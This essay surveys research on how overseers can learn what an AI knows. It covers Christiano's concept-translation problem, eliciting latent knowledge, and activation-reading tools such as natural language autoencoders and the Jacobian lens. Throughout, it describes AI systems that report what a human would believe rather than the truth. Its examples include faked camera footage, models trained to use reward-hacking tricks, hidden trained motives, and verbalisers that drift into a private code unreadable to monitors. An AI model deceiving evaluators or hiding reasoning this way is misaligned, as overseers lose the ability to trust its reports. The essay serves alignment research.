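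Merging two of the AI's outcomes does no harm if both lead to the same later events in human terms. For example, if a field contains machines that stay dormant, the operator loses nothing by hearing only that the field is "healthy". But if the machines are active, the field has a different future from one without them, so merging the two outcomes drops a difference that matters.

The operator in this example goes wrong by translating too early. The operator hears that next year's crops will be healthy, then predicts the following nine years using the human world model, in which healthy fields usually stay healthy. If the AI made the whole ten-year forecast and translated only the final result, the operator would hear "98 percent against 79 percent" and choose plan A without learning what a machine is.

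### Consequences people can understand

Christiano gives more or less this reply to his own example. He argues that events people cannot understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand. He had expected the loss of information in c to be a severe problem, but after more thought he tentatively came to believe it was probably manageable. This view assumes that people have AI help about as capable as whatever might be causing the trouble.

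Part of his argument is that people don't have to evaluate everything now. They can ask the AI to keep them safe, leave them free to think, and keep as many options open as possible. In time they will learn about the tiny machines and everything else the AI knows, and they can then judge whether they were really in control.

The machines might interfere with that thinking, but Christiano expects the interference to leave traces that people could recognise. He imagines machines that slightly bias seemingly random events in people's brains, so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. An AI that understood the bias could tell people that these events all pushed towards paperclips, and they would see that something was wrong without knowing how the machines worked.

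Harm that takes decades raises another difficulty, because an AI may follow the machines in detail for only a few weeks. Christiano answers that if the AI is causing the harm, or could prevent it, it must be reasoning about the long term more abstractly. People can ask about that reasoning without using alien concepts. The AI might leave the reasoning to computers built from tiny machines, but then it must either have general reasons to expect a certain result from them or simulate what they compute, and both give it something it can translate.

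Understanding the machines later won't help people if the harm is already irreversible by the time it shows. Farmers who learn in the eighth year what the machines have been doing cannot get their soil back. This doesn't refute Christiano's reply, because the operator could have asked for the ten-year forecast before approving the plan. But it does mean the operator has to rely entirely on that forecast, because waiting to see what happens is not a safe substitute.

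The AI may not have predicted that far ahead. Christiano's argument about abstract reasoning works best when something is aiming at the harm, which is not true of most side effects. When manufacturers adopted CFCs as refrigerants, nobody was reasoning about the ozone layer, so there was no such reasoning to translate. An AI might likewise choose the machines because they improve the next harvest and never consider the soil after that. Christiano could fairly say that the problem here is the AI's ignorance, not translation. But translation still makes matters worse for the operator, because it leaves out that the plan puts something new in the soil, the one clue that might have prompted a field trial.

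*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar case, in which a small change in the atmosphere has no obvious effect at first but slowly leads people's thinking astray. An AI might be unable to explain why a particular mixture of gases would do this, but it could still follow a rule of thumb that people should go on living in conditions like those they are adapted to, and act cautiously where it is unsure. A similar rule for fields would favour plan A. Christiano, Cotra and Xu regard the problem as a general hazard of fast technological change rather than a failure of alignment. That seems right, although an operator has to deal with it either way. A preference for familiar conditions would also count against useful new technology as well as dangerous technology.

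The reply is weakest when a plan changes how people deliberate. Suppose the active machines affected the farmers' judgement but not the soil. Ten years later the farmers might say they were satisfied with their land, whatever had become of it. An operator who asked in advance whether people would be happy with the result would be told, truthfully, that they would.

Christiano and colleagues accept that the kind of elicitation they study would miss subtle manipulation. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips, and nothing in those five years looks wrong. To address this, the AI could consider many possible futures that look equally good to the viewer today, each with a different advertisement. If the viewer ends up caring about paperclips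 in only one of them, people should distrust that conclusion, even if they cannot say what went wrong.

This clever idea requires the AI to predict what would have happened if other agents had acted differently, and it's unclear whether AI systems could do this reliably. It can also go badly wrong. If most mixtures of gases slowly drive people mad, comparing many atmospheres would make sanity look abnormal. To avoid this, the AI would again need to know which conditions people are adapted to. Christiano and colleagues describe the approach as their current best guess and leave the details for later. The consequences reply looks fairly strong for soil, health and other things people can inspect, provided the forecast is honest and extends far enough ahead. For damage to people's judgement, the reply depends on a method nobody has worked out.

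### An answer that describes what people would believe

Christiano was more worried about a second failure, in which the AI has information that people could easily understand but does not report it. This happens when something corrupts the observations.

Suppose a camera shows a cat in a room. Either there is a cat, or somebody has hacked the camera to show one. People have concepts for both possibilities, and the AI can tell them apart. The intended map c translates the AI's "real cat" as a real cat and its "faked video" as a faked video. But training might produce a different map, which Christiano calls c*:

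c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

This map takes what the AI believes is happening, s′, computes what the camera would show, O′(s′), and returns what a person would infer from that video. A real cat and a faked one produce the same video, so both lead to the same inference. If people think a real cat is 99 times more likely than a hacked camera, the AI will report that there is almost certainly a cat, even when it is certain the video is fake. An AI that uses c* is in effect computing HumanAnswer, applying the human world model to a video the AI has predicted.

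In the farming region, the equivalent would be a third plan under which the crops die while the field cameras replay last year's footage. People already understand both dead crops and replayed video. With c, the AI answers that the crops have failed, but with c* it answers that they are healthy, because someone watching the cameras would think so. This gets worse if the AI searches for the plans with the best answers, since a faked video can show a better harvest than any real field could produce.

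Training could lead to c* because people supply the training answers, and they can do so reliably only where they can tell what is going on. In those cases HumanAnswer and IntendedAnswer agree, so the examples fit both rules. The outcome may then depend on which rule is simpler for a network to learn. HumanAnswer requires only the human world model and a way of reasoning with it, while IntendedAnswer requires c, which could be very complicated. Christiano considered this argument plausible but shaky, and thought c might turn out to be simple.

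Christiano also suggested ways to make training favour the intended map. One relies on c* giving different answers in similar cases. If a hacker makes a small mistake that shows up on screen, c* reports a hacked camera, but if the hacker corrects the mistake, it reports a real cat. The intended map would report hacking both times. Training could penalise such jumps if researchers could tell which states are close together in the AI's world model, but Christiano could not find a way to do this that didn't rely on c* itself. He also considered having AI helpers build better sensors, but people would then need to ask the helpers how the new sensors relate to the world, which brings back the original problem.

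### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit where Christiano worked, restated the problem in the report by Christiano and colleagues. The problem is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report facts that it relies on but its observers cannot see. ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

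The main example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is an AI that operates a vault's many devices to protect a diamond from thieves. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so one that keeps the diamond safe may look the same as one that swaps it for a fake. The researchers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. They hope it will become a "direct translator", which answers using the information in that state, but fear it will become a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person would give after seeing the camera footage, even if that answer is wrong.

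Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works even in the worst case. They treat the search as a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker tries to describe a possible world where that method would produce the human simulator. Several rounds concern the gap between human and AI concepts.

In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault and try to fool a second person who is watching. The operator knows what happened, so a reporter that copies the watcher's beliefs will get some training questions wrong. The breaker imagines a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. It would detect every trick a human operator could devise but miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no human knows. So the builder brings in AI assistants to teach people more science. The breaker answers that training a network may take much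 less computation than gaining knowledge by any method people could follow. For example, a future program might predict how proteins fold, while a program that could also explain each fold would take far more computation to train. The builder next proposes a search for the changes to human beliefs that would most improve people's predictions. But the best set of beliefs may not include the concepts of a diamond or a thief, and a person who adopted it could no longer say whether the diamond was safe.

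The builder then tries to penalise bad reporters directly, for instance by favouring simple reporters. This works if translation is simpler than simulating human reasoning. But if the predictor models the world in low-level physics, a translator may have to work up from fields to atoms to molecules to bodies just to count the people in a room. Simulating a human doesn't become more complex in the same way, so the human simulator is simpler when the predictor is large enough. A penalty on computing time seems more promising, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but the breaker has an answer to that too, though a weaker one.

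The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. But a bad reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary as much as required while still reflecting only what a person might believe.

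The report covers only what it calls narrow elicitation. The AI must answer questions that people already understand, in cases where the right answer is clear, but it does not have to explain new concepts or mention events that people have no way to ask about. Suppose Bob's brain contains tiny machines that nobody could understand. If someone asks him for a random number and the machines make him say seven, the AI may attribute this to chance. If someone asks him for the capital of France and the machines make him say Paris, the AI must not claim that he is remembering what he learned at school. A complete solution to this narrow version of ELK would leave the concept gap open. An operator could ask about the crops in ten years' time and trust the answer, but could not find out what the machines are.

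Christiano and colleagues think this may be enough for safety, for much the same reason Christiano gave in the earlier reply. If AI keeps people safe while they grow wiser, they can leave the harder questions to their future selves.

### Where the work stands

In 2021 Christiano estimated that there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) has a worst-case solution, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. Nobody has found such a solution. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that one broad class of methods cannot guarantee success. They call an agent honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and they assume that the evaluator rewards whichever answer seems most probable to the evaluator.

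Two proofs show how training can produce a dishonest AI. In the first, the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict. Every agent that performs as well as possible in training will then copy those mistakes and so be dishonest. In the second, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that has no preference among equally capable agents may then produce one that predicts the evaluator. For example, an AI might learn to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI might learn either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's labels. The two policies differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

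These results don't rule out honest AI. The second result concerns what may happen, so methods that look inside the network or otherwise favour honest agents could still work. The proofs also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this sets ontology mismatch aside, and they ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable with no counterpart in the AI's world model. The guarantee already fails when everyone shares the same concepts, so a mismatch is unlikely to restore it.

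Experiments have gone better than the theory might suggest, though on easier problems. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a language model with a second, honest persona that researchers can switch on to reveal what the model knows. One test used a model that Anthropic had trained to use made-up tricks meant to raise its score from an automatic grader. The honest persona detected the tricks with 96 percent accuracy. When the researchers switched it on in an empty conversation and told it to talk about itself, it often admitted to the tricks and listed some of them. One limit, according to the paper, is that some reliance on shortcuts is unavoidable because another model generated the training data. A more important limit, for an operator who lacks the concepts a plan depends on, is that all of the tricks could be described in English.

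*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers train a model under several labelled levels of oversight, from weak to strong. They then ask for the answer it would give to an ideal evaluator, hoping that it will extend the pattern beyond any evaluator used in training. The model could extend the pattern wrongly and answer as if to a very attentive person who still has only human concepts, and who would therefore miss the attack based on unknown facts about transistors.

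Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. According to his post *Returning to ARC*, ARC now tries to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which would let researchers calculate how a network will behave without running it. At present, researchers must test a model to find out how often it solves a certain type of maths problem. ARC hopes to explain why a model does well in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to train it better. Researchers might learn from such an explanation, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

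The plan depends on every computational phenomenon having a good explanation, and on that explanation being not much harder to find than the phenomenon itself. Christiano thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. These are one person's estimates, and he has an interest in the project. Even a successful explanation might be far too long for an operator to read. It could show that an AI's answers depend on the state of the crops rather than on what the cameras will record, but it would not necessarily teach the operator anything about the machines.

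### When the human category gives out

ELK assumes the questions it deals with have right answers. But sometimes c has no correct value, because the human category is too imprecise to cover the case.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied this problem from the side of the agent. An agent has an ontological crisis when it replaces its world model and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. For example, programmers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, it may have nothing to apply the goal to. One way round this is to define the goal by the agent's own sensor readings, which remain available whatever theory it adopts. de Blanc rejects this because people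 care about the world, and an agent might tamper with readings that merely stand in for it.

He proposes a map φ from the states of the new world model to those of the old one, just as c maps the AI's world model to the human one. The agent values a new state by translating it with φ and looking up the value of the result. Choosing φ also requires a second map, from the old model to the new one. A good pair of maps lets the agent use either model in place of the other. Suppose the agent translates its situation into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. A map that labels fields "healthy" whether or not they contain active machines does badly by this standard, because the two kinds of field have different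 futures.

de Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search for the best φ matched the new end squares to the old ones, and the squares next to them to their old neighbours. The middle square had no natural counterpart, so φ divided it between the two old inner squares, with weights of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent's goal survives, since the right end is still the right end.

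But if the agent had wanted to stand in the second square from the left, the new middle square would be worth about half as much as success. The agent knows exactly which square it occupies, so the half does not reflect uncertainty about its location, and no further observation would settle whether the middle square counts as the old second square. The method also works only for small models with a finite number of states, and de Blanc calls it ad hoc, so it gives little guidance on how to divide a richer human category.

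Death became such a category in the twentieth century. For most of history, a person whose heart and breathing stopped lost all brain function within minutes, and a person whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, so doctors could judge death by the heartbeat. Machines then separated heartbeat from brain function, as *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* explains. A ventilator could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had failed, and a heart-lung machine could keep the brain alive during surgery while the heart was stopped.

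In 1957 an American couple, Hugh and Lucy Smith, were in a car accident. Hugh died at the scene, and Lucy remained unconscious until she died in hospital 17 days later. A petitioner offered medical evidence that they had died at the same moment, because neither ever regained consciousness. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas refused to consider this evidence, because it treated it as a settled scientific fact that someone who is unconscious but breathing is not dead.

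Ten years later, the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School, in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The patient must not respond even to intense pain, must not move or breathe unaided, and must have no reflexes. A recording that shows no electrical activity in the brain confirms the diagnosis. Doctors must rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs as causes, and must repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later. The committee also advised them to declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be turning it off on someone who was still legally alive.

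In 1958, even an AI with perfect knowledge of medicine could not have discovered whether such a patient was alive. It could have judged by breathing and heartbeat, the usual signs of life, or by the chance of recovery that doctors had relied on those signs to show. The signs and the chance of recovery had always gone together, so past usage did not determine which one mattered. The Harvard committee proposed a new definition partly to relieve families and hospitals of the burden of such patients and to end controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. These may be good reasons, but they are not facts about the patient that better measurements could have revealed.

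People still disagree about the answer. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* criticises the committee for introducing a new definition without a coherent concept of death, and notes that disputes began almost at once. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) describes three positions from the 1970s. Some philosophers thought that permanent loss of consciousness was enough for death, even if the patient could still breathe. Others argued that a patient is dead only when the brain has been physically destroyed. Most people settled on the loss of all brain function, and a model law of 1980 accepted either this or the loss of circulation and breathing. Clinton explains that the drafters avoided the philosophical question so that more people could agree to the law. An attempt to revise the law began in 2020 and stopped in 2023 without agreement, partly because doctors cannot reliably test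 every brain function.

Christiano and colleagues remark that once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. This history counts somewhat against that remark. Ventilators made it unclear whether certain patients were alive, but hospitals had introduced them to save lives, and they did. A good plan can also produce cases that existing categories do not cover, and an operator who took every such case as a sign of disaster would have rejected the ventilator.

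If an AI has to choose a value for c in such a case, it makes a moral or legal decision on people's behalf and presents it as a fact. In a 2021 discussion, Christiano asks whether c should be rounded to "sick" or "not sick" if Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill. He would prefer the AI to describe the complication, even if it could not explain everything it knew. This would also be better for a patient on a ventilator. The AI could report that the heart is beating, the machine is doing the breathing, and the brain will not recover. People in 1958 had the concepts to understand each of these statements, and they would still have had to decide for themselves whether to call the patient dead.

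## Measuring how much of an AI's internal state survives translation into words

Nobody can write down Christiano's map c for a real AI system, because nobody has a list of the AI's possible trajectories or of a person's. As a more modest step, researchers can turn a language model's activations into words and measure how much of each activation the words preserve. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two methods for reading activations: natural language autoencoders in May and the Jacobian lens in July.

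### A round trip through text

A translation of an activation is hard to judge because nobody has a correct one to compare it with. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, address this by translating in both directions. They make three copies of a language model and take activations from the first, which they leave unchanged. They train the second, the verbaliser, to turn an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and the third, the reconstructor, to turn those paragraphs back into an activation without seeing the original. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the paragraphs must have contained enough information to rebuild it.

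Write h for the original activation, z for the text, and AR(z) for the activation that the reconstructor builds from the text. Training tries to reduce the average squared distance between the two activations, which is called the loss:

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

The average, E, covers activations from a large body of text and the explanations the verbaliser might write for each one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, as training makes it more likely to write explanations that lead to small reconstruction errors.

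The paper reports the results as a fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from ignoring the text and always guessing the average. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

For example, suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and an AI had just read a report on a field in the farming region. The first number is 3 if the crops are healthy and −3 if they are failing. The second is 1 if the soil contains tiny machines and −1 if it does not. If all four combinations are equally common, the average activation is (0, 0), and guessing that average gives a squared error of 3² + 1² = 10 every time.

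Suppose the verbaliser's explanation covers only the crops. The reconstructor gets the first number right, but its best guess for the second is 0, so the error is 1 and the FVE is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If the explanation covered only the machines, the error would be 9 and the FVE would be 0.1. The crops-only explanation scores much higher even though it leaves out what the operator most needs to know.

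The verbaliser at first writes nonsense, because the model it was copied from never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and describe what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on these descriptions, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount to the FVE, so progress slows over time.

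The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code, as AI agents have done when training rewarded only success at a shared task. In some early runs without the Claude-written descriptions, the text became garbled while FVE rose. The descriptions give the verbaliser a readable style to start from, and a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour helps preserve that style.

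Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The activations rebuilt from the altered text were only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the writing got steadily worse during training, and the team thinks enough further training would probably produce a code.

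### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

An explanation could fit an activation well yet be unrelated to what the model does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing explanations. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and read the activation at the end of the line. The explanation suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations. They added the difference to the model's own activation.

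Adding enough of this difference stopped the model from ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This may be because the plan is spread over several layers or words, or because the reconstructor rebuilds it imperfectly.

Adding anything mouse-like to a model might make it write about mice, so a second test used an edit that did not mention the expected output. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and again added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change, so the explanation had apparently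 captured something that affected the choice. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers varied with small details of the prompt.

### True themes and invented details

The explanations often contain false details. In the rabbit example, one explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model extract the checkable claims from many explanations and compare them with the original text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually still related to the subject. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for several nearby words.

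The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, even as the FVE rose. One reason may be that a false detail can help the reconstructor. For example, the name of the wrong Korean king still indicates the right country and period. The team found some support for this when they deleted claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction most, and deleting a false claim related to the subject damaged it more than deleting an unrelated one. The results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

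Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises reading the explanations for their themes and confirming them by other means. This works well for investigating a model's odd behaviour. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect the training data. There they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. In a separate test, AI auditors had to discover a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Without access to the training data, auditors with an autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors with other tools.

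An operator vetting a plan can't rely on themes to the same extent, because side effects often depend on details. For example, the theme "adds something new to the soil" leaves out what the plan adds and how much. The operator also has no text against which to check a claim about the model's own reasoning, whereas anyone can check an invented quotation against the prompt. If the reasoning uses a concept the operator lacks, they may not notice that the claim is odd.

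Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score measures the wrong thing, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a false account of what the activation does. In the farming example, if the verbaliser swapped "healthy" and "failing" when describing the crops, and the reconstructor learned the same swap, the FVE would still be 0.9. Such a blunt reversal is unlikely in practice because both networks start from ordinary English, but the score does not penalise it.

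*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores explanations with a second, independent reconstructor as well as the one that trained alongside the verbaliser. A reconstructor that hadn't learned the reversal would take "failing" at its usual meaning and build the wrong activation. This is a good check for private conventions, but I would not expect it to catch the wrong Korean king, which would point any reader to the right period. <br>

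*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether better reconstruction makes explanations more useful, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Some of the results favour the method. When asked to judge when a piece of prose was written, or what the writer's native language was, the model was usually more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the prose itself. The explanations had brought out information that the model contained but could not report.

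All of their scores improved over the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing a text's historical period and the technique behind a mathematics answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information that helps reconstruction more. An explanation has limited space, so the verbaliser in the farming example would improve reconstruction by using that space to describe the crops.

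They also trained the verbaliser for 50 extra rounds with a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, however, the explanations became vague and hedged. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) first recovers the source text from an activation, then has a separate model answer questions about that text, so that people can inspect the step in between. This improved recovery of the gist by up to 17.1 percentage points over the best earlier method, and recovery of details by up to 9.3. Both approaches can be checked against what the model read, but that helps less when an operator wants to know what the model concluded.

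### The Jacobian lens

The second method, the Jacobian lens, takes less compute and produces a list of words instead of paragraphs. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later.

A language model processes text in layers, and its state at the last layer determines a score for every word in its vocabulary. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case, it records how much each number in the final state would change after a tiny change to each number in an earlier activation. The slopes depend on the text, so the researchers computed them for a thousand texts and took the average:

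J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here ℓ is the layer of the activation, t is its position in the text, and t′ is the same position or any later one. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this average table, apply the model's usual final step to turn the result into word scores, and take the highest-scoring words as the reading.

Averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from the effects of one particular text. For example, if a small change in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.4 in one text, 0.2 in a second and 0 in a third, the average slope is 0.2. If a direction raised the score by 0.3 in half of all texts and lowered it by 0.3 in the other half, the average would be zero, and the lens would miss the direction even though it affected the score in every text.

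The paper's simplest example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the lens at the model's middle layers. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. So the model was using the step that the lens had found, at least in most cases.

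### A tenth of the variance

The researchers call the states that the model is ready to put into words the "J-space". The lens gives one direction for each token, which is a word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. A state is in the J-space if it is a sum of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The definition limits the number because there are more directions than numbers in an activation, so enough of them could be combined to build practically any activation. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest state in the J-space, and the rest lies outside.

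After subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, the J-space part never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in activations at the middle layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes this as less than a tenth of the model's overall activity. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, cautions that variance does not translate directly into an amount of information.

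The paper's own experiments support this. The researchers split the activation pattern for a concept, such as a sport or a country, into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and then tried to change the item. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the other parts, which accounted for about 93 percent of the variance, did so in only 5 percent.

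The lens is designed to find directions that affect the model's output, so their effect on it is not very surprising. The results for unstated steps such as "spider" are more informative. Exchanging the J-space parts changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials, while exchanging the rest did so in 28 percent. The latter figure fell to 6 percent when the researchers also held the J-space part fixed.

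They then suppressed the J-space more generally. They removed the ten most active word directions at each position, over a range of layers, sparing any word the model was about to produce. The model could still write fluently, answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was positive, and find answers in a passage. But its accuracy on questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero under the heaviest suppression. It also became worse than a smaller Claude model at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

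This is fairly encouraging for an operator. If a plan requires new reasoning in several steps, some of it has a good chance of showing up in the model's written output or in the J-space. Well-practised processing is harder to see. In one experiment, the model continued a passage with lines of about 46 characters and broke its own lines in the right places. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

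So a model can base a decision on a quantity that doesn't appear in the part of its state that the lens reads. The paper acknowledges that the lens might miss a harmful behaviour in the same way if training had made it routine. People at least know to ask about line length, which isn't true of a concept they lack.

### Concepts without a word

The lens can directly show only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material an AI reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to put together. The list also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. A reading with "machines", "soil" and "damage" might mean that the machines damage the soil, or that they repair damage to it.

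Some readings make no sense to the researchers, who do not know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or meaningful lists they have failed to recognise. A concept that people lack might well produce a list like this, but so would a flaw in the method. Altering the underlying pattern, as Pierucci and colleagues propose, could help tell the two apart.

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to comment on the work. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda finds the main claims convincing and reports replicating the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of mistakes or a weaker model. In questions like the spider one, swapping the final answers worked better than swapping the intermediate steps, so those results are weak evidence about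 whether Qwen used the steps. Nanda expects the lens to miss some important concepts and raise many false alarms, and regards it mainly as a source of hypotheses to test.

Nanda's team also found a pattern that the Claude experiments had not. When Qwen read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous sentences, Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, and some of them stand for a whole phrase. Pushing the model away from the "what does it mean" tokens made it worse at recognising wordplay. The results are preliminary, but Nanda suspects that models with English vocabularies have similar patterns that the lens has no single token for. People understand the idea of an ambiguous sentence, but whether they can see it in a reading may depend on which phrases have their own token.

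*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to names of several tokens by comparing candidate phrases with the activation. This should help with "prompt injection", but less with the tiny machines, since a candidate phrase has to come from existing language. Natural language autoencoders can instead describe an unfamiliar thing in a sentence, as one might describe a compressor to a tenth-century builder. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may hold some information in a form it cannot express in language. For instance, a model with a secret trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it. They don't know how common this is.

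### What an operator could do with the numbers

FVE measures how well a whole neural network can rebuild an activation from several paragraphs of text. The J-space figure is the share of an activation that a few word directions can account for when added together. Neither an FVE of 0.7 nor the J-space figure of 10 percent is the percentage of a model's thoughts that can be put into words.

Unlike a human reader, the reconstructor contains the model's own early layers, so when an explanation quotes or describes the text the model was reading, it can reconstruct much of the activation from that. A good score may therefore depend heavily on information about the input, which the operator already has.

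The unexplained part could also be routine information rather than alien concepts. Activations have to keep track of grammar, punctuation and the position of the current word, and the J-lens researchers found that the features outside the J-space were mostly of this kind. An operator could safely ignore nearly all of them. But in the farming example, the tiny machines accounted for only a tenth of the variance, and they determined which plan was better. Even with an FVE of 0.99, the missing hundredth might matter.

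The published scores are also averages over mostly ordinary text, such as web pages and books. A plan that relies on a new scientific mechanism is likely to produce unusual activations, and a few badly translated ones would hardly change the average. Measuring the reconstruction error on the plan under review would give operators a more relevant figure. An error much larger than usual would be a good reason to delay approval and investigate, though a normal error would not be a good reason to approve the plan.

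A natural language autoencoder reads the activation at one layer and one position, so even an accurate explanation covers only that activation. The choice of layer can greatly affect what the explanation reveals. In the test with the hidden motive, an autoencoder trained on a layer near the middle of the model revealed the idea behind the odd behaviour, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed only some of the behaviours. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every position is impractical in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

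Bazzani and Mossing tried to save effort by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average. Averaging made it easier to notice that a model was making up a result, because the signs were present throughout the invented passage. But a secret word that was prominent at only one point became harder to recover. An operator would have to choose the length of the stretch without knowing which kind of signal to expect.

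A person could read an AI's activations correctly at every moment and still not understand its plan. In the city's plan for its traffic lights, the activations behind each instruction might be about giving one junction two extra seconds of green, while the traffic jam comes from all forty thousand instructions together.

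## Allowing only plans that overseers can follow, and what this costs

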